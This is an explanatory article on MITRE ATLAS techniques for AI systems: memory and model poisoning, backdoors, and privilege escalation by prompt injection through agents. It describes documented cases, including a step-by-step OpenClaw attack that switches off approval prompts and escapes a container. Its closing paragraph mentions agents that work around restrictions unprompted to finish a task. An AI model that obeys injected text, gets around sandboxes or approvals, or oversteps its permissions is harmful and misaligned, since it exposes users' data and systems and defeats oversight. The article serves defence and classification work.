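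In a July 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security altered an open language model to give a false answer about a particular fact, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The alteration was in the weights, so it would survive a restart or a reinstallation from the same file. Hugging Face could take the model down, but this would not repair copies people had already downloaded.

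In 2024 Embrace the Red demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's memory by hiding instructions in a shared Google document. When a user asked ChatGPT about the document, the model saved invented facts about the user. These carried over into new, unrelated conversations, even after the original conversation was closed.

Morris II, a worm that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated in March 2024, used a malicious email to change the index of incoming mail that an email assistant consulted when drafting replies. The email contained instructions for the assistant to copy those same instructions into its reply, together with private data. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply. Deleting the first email would not stop the worm, because every infected reply carried another copy.

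### Planted recommendations

Businesses have since used memory poisoning for advertising. On 10 February, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had examined links in 60 days of email traffic and found memory-poisoning prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. It traced the practice to free tools whose makers promised to help websites "build presence in AI memory". Some of the prompts promoted health or finance sites, and one promoted a security company.

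These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants saved a recommendation. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

In July, MITRE still rated memory poisoning as Demonstrated rather than Realized. Perhaps this is because a Realized rating requires a threat actor, and Microsoft describes those responsible as legitimate businesses.

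### Why a password reset doesn't help

Intruders on ordinary networks often create a new account or a scheduled task, which makes the operating system run their program at set times. An administrator can list and delete these. Changing passwords and rebuilding infected machines removes much of the intruders' remaining access.

Rebuilding a server doesn't repair a poisoned model, because the new server will probably fetch the same model file. A backdoor trained into the model can't be deleted on its own, because it consists of small differences among billions of numbers. A poisoned memory is much easier to remove because it is only a line of text, but it may look exactly like a preference the user once expressed.

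To recover, the developer has to retrain the model, roll it back to an earlier version, or purge the bad text, and each option requires knowing which data or model version was clean. A backup made after the poisoning will restore the poisoned data or model. If the poisoning happened at the start of training, no clean version of that model exists, and the developer has to train again or use a different model. Purging an index can be laborious because an agent may have copied the bad text into summaries, replies and memories.

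MITRE recommends keeping a record of where each dataset came from and how it has changed (AML.M0025), so that a developer who discovers a bad source can work out which models were trained on it. A checksum (AML.M0014) recorded when a dataset was compiled would reveal whether data hosted at an expired domain had later been replaced. Checksums would not have exposed PoisonGPT, because the attacker published the model.

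Defenders can also test models for backdoors before using them (AML.M0008), but this is difficult if they don't know the trigger. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks. The researchers consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, which works regardless of how the model was poisoned.

To protect an agent's memories, MITRE advises recording the source of each entry, keeping earlier versions that are known to be good, and setting rules for how long entries last (AML.M0031). Expiry limits the damage from poisoned entries that nobody notices, but it also deletes entries the user wanted to keep. It can also fail if a poisoned entry contains an instruction to save it again, so MITRE recommends watching for repeated updates that the agent writes itself. Microsoft suggests that users look through their saved memories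 and delete any they don't remember creating.

### Is a poisoned model a foothold?

A lasting change does not always give the attacker access. Mithril Security could not have used PoisonGPT to get into the computers of people who downloaded it, and Tay's attackers could only talk to it, as anyone could.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor gives the attacker a full foothold. The attacker can rewrite the script on the server at any time, so a document planted before training could eventually let them run new code on a stranger's machine, although they can't choose whose.

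A lasting change could reasonably count as persistence only if the attacker can still do something through it, such as set off a trigger, receive data or send new instructions. By that test, most backdoors and many poisoned tools would count, while PoisonGPT and the planted recommendations would fit better under Impact, the ATLAS tactic for manipulating or damaging AI systems. The argument for the broader category is that, in practice, the defender has to find and remove the change either way, and may not know at first what the attacker can do with it.

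Until mid-2026, MITRE listed training data poisoning under both Persistence and Resource Development, the tactic for what attackers prepare in advance. On 31 July it introduced a separate technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), for releasing poisoned datasets, models and tools. This separates publishing the poisoned material from its effect on a trained model. MITRE still lists Training Data Poisoning under Persistence, even when the attacker never had any access to maintain.

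## How do attackers gain permissions through an AI system?

An AI agent already has permissions that an attacker lacks, and it acts on text that the attacker can write. The attacker can therefore use the agent's permissions without stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw, the usual ways to gain permissions on an ordinary network. ATLAS calls this technique AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053).

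### The confused deputy

Until September 2025, MITRE called the technique LLM Plugin Compromise. The new name is more exact because the plugin, or tool, may not be compromised. An email tool that sends a message to an attacker's address is working as its developer intended. Tampering with a tool is now a separate technique, AI Agent Tool Poisoning.

The fault lies in the agent, which acts as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who had no right to change the system's billing file named it as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

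An agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler because it may take instructions from any text it reads. Ordinary permission checks don't help much, since they test whether the program performing an action has the rights to do it, and the agent does.

### One call, three tactics

MITRE lists tool invocation under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, the tactic for moving from one system to another. All three apply if instructions injected through an email make an AI sales assistant export a customer database. The call runs an operation the attacker chose (Execution), uses access the attacker lacks (Privilege Escalation), and reaches from a mailbox into a separate system (Lateral Movement).

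MITRE assigns only one tactic to each step in a case study, however, and its choices are inconsistent. When Jamieson O'Reilly's poisoned skill made an agent run a shell command, MITRE labelled the tool call as Privilege Escalation. When the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make OpenClaw run a script, MITRE labelled the step as Execution. A search by tactic will therefore miss some attacks of this kind, so it is better to search by technique.

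The permissions an attacker gains also depend on where the agent runs. In August 2025 researchers at SafeBreach, another security company, hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Google's Gemini assistant read a title when the user asked about upcoming events, and followed the hidden instructions after the user sent a later reply such as "Thanks". In the web version, Gemini could delete calendar events. On an Android phone, it could also control lights and a boiler, or open Zoom and stream the victim's video to the attacker.

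### The ChatGPT plugin case

In May 2023, Embrace the Red attacked ChatGPT through WebPilot, a plugin that fetched web pages. That November, MITRE (2023) used the case to introduce its generative-AI update.

The attacker could publish a web page but initially had no access to the user's conversation. ChatGPT could read the conversation, fetch pages, display images from other servers and call other plugins. Instructions on the attacker's page made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the conversation. Loading the image sent that address, including the conversation, to the attacker's server. The researcher also made ChatGPT call a plugin from the travel company Expedia without the user requesting it.

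MITRE labels only the Expedia call as Privilege Escalation and puts the theft under Exfiltration. The theft is the clearer gain for the attacker, though, because the case study doesn't mention a booking or any other result from the Expedia call. The call matters because text that arrived through one plugin could trigger another, so a harmless plugin that reads pages could give an attacker access to one with much greater powers.

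### The Copilot case

Zenity's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, described above as RAG poisoning, also includes a Privilege Escalation step. The attacker could initially only email an employee. Copilot could search the employee's mail and other company sources, and the injected instructions limited that search to the attacker's message.

The attacker gained control of Copilot's answer to a question about bank details, but did not gain an account and could not make a payment without the employee. The case study describes the search tool as "compromised", although the researchers changed only how Copilot used it.

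This is a weak example of gaining permissions. EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Copilot in 2025, is a stronger one. An email made Copilot search data that the user could access and send some of it to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. MITRE reports that Microsoft has fixed the flaw and that there is no evidence that it was used in real attacks.

Zenity's case contains all three tactics, in an unusual order. Persistence comes first, when the email enters the index. Execution follows when an employee's question retrieves the email, and Privilege Escalation occurs when Copilot narrows its search. Intruders on ordinary networks generally have to run code before they can secure lasting access, but here the text could stay in the index until someone asked a question that retrieved it.

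### Stolen accounts and escapes from containers

Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) follows ATT&CK closely. For AI services, the credentials are often API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in. Storm-2139, a group that Microsoft sued, used customers' exposed credentials to enter their Azure OpenAI accounts. MITRE labels that step Initial Access. The technique counts as Privilege Escalation when the credentials give intruders more rights than they already had. In the attacks on Ray clusters, for example, intruders could collect Hugging Face tokens that might have let them replace the victims' models.

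In Escape to Host (AML.T0105), an attacker gets out of a container, an isolated environment for running software, and onto the host machine. As in ordinary attacks, the attacker can exploit a weakness in the isolation. With an agent, the attacker may only have to change a setting so that the agent runs its commands outside the container.

A container also does not protect secrets stored inside it. In January 2026 O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet, some with no login. At least one agent ran commands as root, the account with full administrative rights, though only within its container. But various panels also displayed keys for Anthropic, Telegram, Slack and Signal, which an attacker could have used elsewhere without escaping a container.

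### Does a jailbreak raise privilege?

LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which gets past a model's safety training or guardrails, has no ATT&CK counterpart. MITRE lists it under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion.

The argument for classifying jailbreaking as Privilege Escalation is that a model's restrictions work like permissions. The developer decides which requests the model will carry out, and a jailbreak lets the user get it to carry out others. Bruce Schneier, Ben Nassi and colleagues take this view in their 2026 "promptware kill chain", which treats attacks through prompts as a kind of malware that proceeds in stages. In this scheme, prompt injection is Initial Access, and jailbreaking is Privilege Escalation, comparable to an ordinary user becoming an administrator. Poisoning memory or a retrieval index provides Persistence.

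ATLAS instead puts prompt injection under Execution, and its tactics have no fixed order. The kill chain shows more clearly how an attack develops, but it makes jailbreaking look more necessary than it is. Neither the ChatGPT nor the Copilot case study includes a jailbreak step. Reading a web page and searching email were normal tasks, so perhaps the attackers had no refusal to overcome.

The opposing argument is that a jailbreak changes only the model's behaviour. The model still has the same accounts, files and tools. If it has no tools, the attacker gets text or images that the developer wanted to withhold, which may do serious harm but doesn't give access to any other system. Storm-2139 used stolen credentials to get into Azure OpenAI accounts. It also built software to bypass the service's safeguards, which the group's customers used to make sexual images of celebrities without their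 consent. The bypass affected only what the service would produce.

The first argument is stronger when the model has tools. In the university study of 11 language-model frameworks, some agents refused to run the researchers' code until the researchers used simple jailbreaks. The refusal was the only barrier to a tool that could run code, so overcoming it was as useful as gaining a permission. MITRE still labels this jailbreak Defense Evasion. It uses the same label in HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw and in an exercise where a PDF made Claude's computer-use agent delete files.

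A jailbreak gives a user new permissions only where a developer has relied on the model's refusals to control access. If software outside the model limits each tool to what the user is allowed to do, the user's permissions stay the same after a jailbreak.

### An OpenClaw attack from link to host

MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw in February because it can act on its user's machine "without continuous human oversight". In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that the team mapped reported attacks to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on.

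One of the attacks was DepthFirst's malicious link, which exploited a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. MITRE divides it into nine steps:

| Step | What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | DepthFirst wrote a script | AML.T0017 Develop Capabilities | Resource Development |
| S01 | DepthFirst put the script on a website | AML.T0079 Stage Capabilities | Resource Development |
| S02 | The victim clicked a link, and the browser ran the script | AML.T0011.003 User Execution: Malicious Link | Execution |
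| S03 | OpenClaw's control page sent its access token to DepthFirst | AML.T0106 Exploitation for Credential Access | Credential Access |
| S04 | The script used the victim's browser to get around a limit on outside connections | AML.T0107 Exploitation for Defense Evasion | Defense Evasion |
| S05 | The script logged in with the stolen token | AML.T0012 Valid Accounts | Privilege Escalation |
| S06 | The script switched off requests for the user's approval | AML.T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Defense Evasion |
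| S07 | The script made OpenClaw run commands outside its container | AML.T0105 Escape to Host | Privilege Escalation |
| S08 | The script ran commands on the victim's machine | AML.T0050 Command and Scripting Interpreter | Execution |

No step has the Persistence label, although ATLAS lists Modify AI Agent Configuration under both Persistence and Defense Evasion. MITRE chose Defense Evasion because the immediate purpose was to avoid a warning. The new settings would presumably have remained after the victim closed the browser, so in practice the attack involved all three tactics.

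In HiddenLayer's attack, the same technique is labeled Persistence. The attack's script added text to a file that OpenClaw included in its standing instructions. From then on, whenever the user greeted the agent, it fetched new tasks from HiddenLayer's server and carried them out.

DepthFirst's attack script sent commands directly to the software that controls the agent, without sending the language model a prompt, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. Tool invocation appears in the other three OpenClaw case studies from that month but not in this one. Defenders may be able to block attacks that go through the model at the tool invocation step, but they also have to protect the control software.

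According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 automatically connected to an address supplied in a link and sent the token there. Version 2026.1.29 fixed this. The record covers only the token leak, and an attacker who obtained a token another way might still have been able to change the same settings.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) records that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" on 3 February but knew only of a proof-of-concept exploit.

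### Limiting the agent's authority

The most direct defence is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires (AML.M0026). For example, an assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. Least privilege is harder to apply to general-purpose agents because people buy them to do many things, and the full set of permissions may be large even if each task needs few of them.

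MITRE also recommends that an agent working for one person have no permissions that person lacks (AML.M0027), and that tools shared between agents apply the restrictions of whichever agent calls them (AML.M0028). These measures work well when the attacker is a user of the system. For example, MathGPT's server held a secret key that no visitor was entitled to see, and code running with only a visitor's permissions could not have displayed it.

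They do much less against an outsider who sends text to someone else's agent. In EchoLeak, Copilot searched only data that the user was allowed to read, so running it with the user's permissions would have changed nothing. Stopping that attack requires restricting what the agent may do after reading an outsider's text, or where it may send data.

Segmentation (AML.M0032) puts boundaries around tools and data, for example by running code in a sandbox with limited network access. The boundary has to cover every tool. Microsoft's researchers showed this in 2026 with a version of Anthropic's Claude Code that works on projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Shell commands ran in a sandbox without the project's secrets, but the tool for reading files ran outside it. Injected text made Claude read a secret key through the file tool. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in May, six days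 after Microsoft reported the problem.

The OpenClaw attack shows another weakness in segmentation, because the token that let the script give commands also let it turn off the sandbox. A sandbox offers little protection if whoever controls the agent can disable it, so changing its settings needs to require separate credentials.

Human approval (AML.M0029) can stop a harmful action that every technical check has allowed. MITRE suggests matching the amount of approval to the consequences, with several approvers for the most serious actions. But the case studies include three ways around it:

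- DepthFirst's script switched the approval requests off.
- O'Reilly's skill did trigger a request, but the command contacted a domain whose name resembled the skill registry's, and the user approved it.
- In the Copilot case, the person making the payment was the target of the deception, so asking that person to confirm it would have added little.

Approval works best when the person sees exactly what the agent will do and can check it against a source outside the agent. For a payment, this could mean calling the supplier on a known number. Frequent requests to approve trivial actions slow the work down and probably make people less careful.

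### Delegation between agents

Critics of ATLAS argue that it does not cover delegation between agents or attacks on the protocols that connect them. Delegation extends the confused-deputy problem across a chain of agents. An attacker might get a low-privilege agent to pass a request to one with more privileges, which accepts the request because it came from a colleague's agent.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, covers these dangers in its December 2025 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. The entry "Identity and Privilege Abuse" includes authority passed from one agent to another, and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" covers forged or altered messages between agents.

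The criticism is largely correct about delegation. In release 2026.07, MITRE lists only three techniques under Lateral Movement: phishing, tool invocation, and the use of stolen tokens or cookies. An analyst could record the powerful agent as a tool of the weaker one, but this would hide which agent trusted which and whose permissions applied. LLM Prompt Self-Replication covers text that spreads between models, which may happen without a transfer of authority. One mitigation mentions limits on "delegation depth", but its purpose is to stop agents from using too much computing power.

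The criticism about protocols is only partly right. ATLAS covers malicious MCP servers in detail, including poisoned tool descriptions and responses. It can also record a flaw in a connection under a general exploitation technique, as it does for OpenClaw. However, it has no specific technique for forging or replaying a message between two honest agents. A lack of real incidents would not justify this omission, because ATLAS has a Feasible rating for attacks that have worked only in research.

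ATLAS also assumes there is an attacker, so it does not cover agents that exceed their permissions without anyone prompting them to. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its user's task might still do as much damage as a hijacked one.
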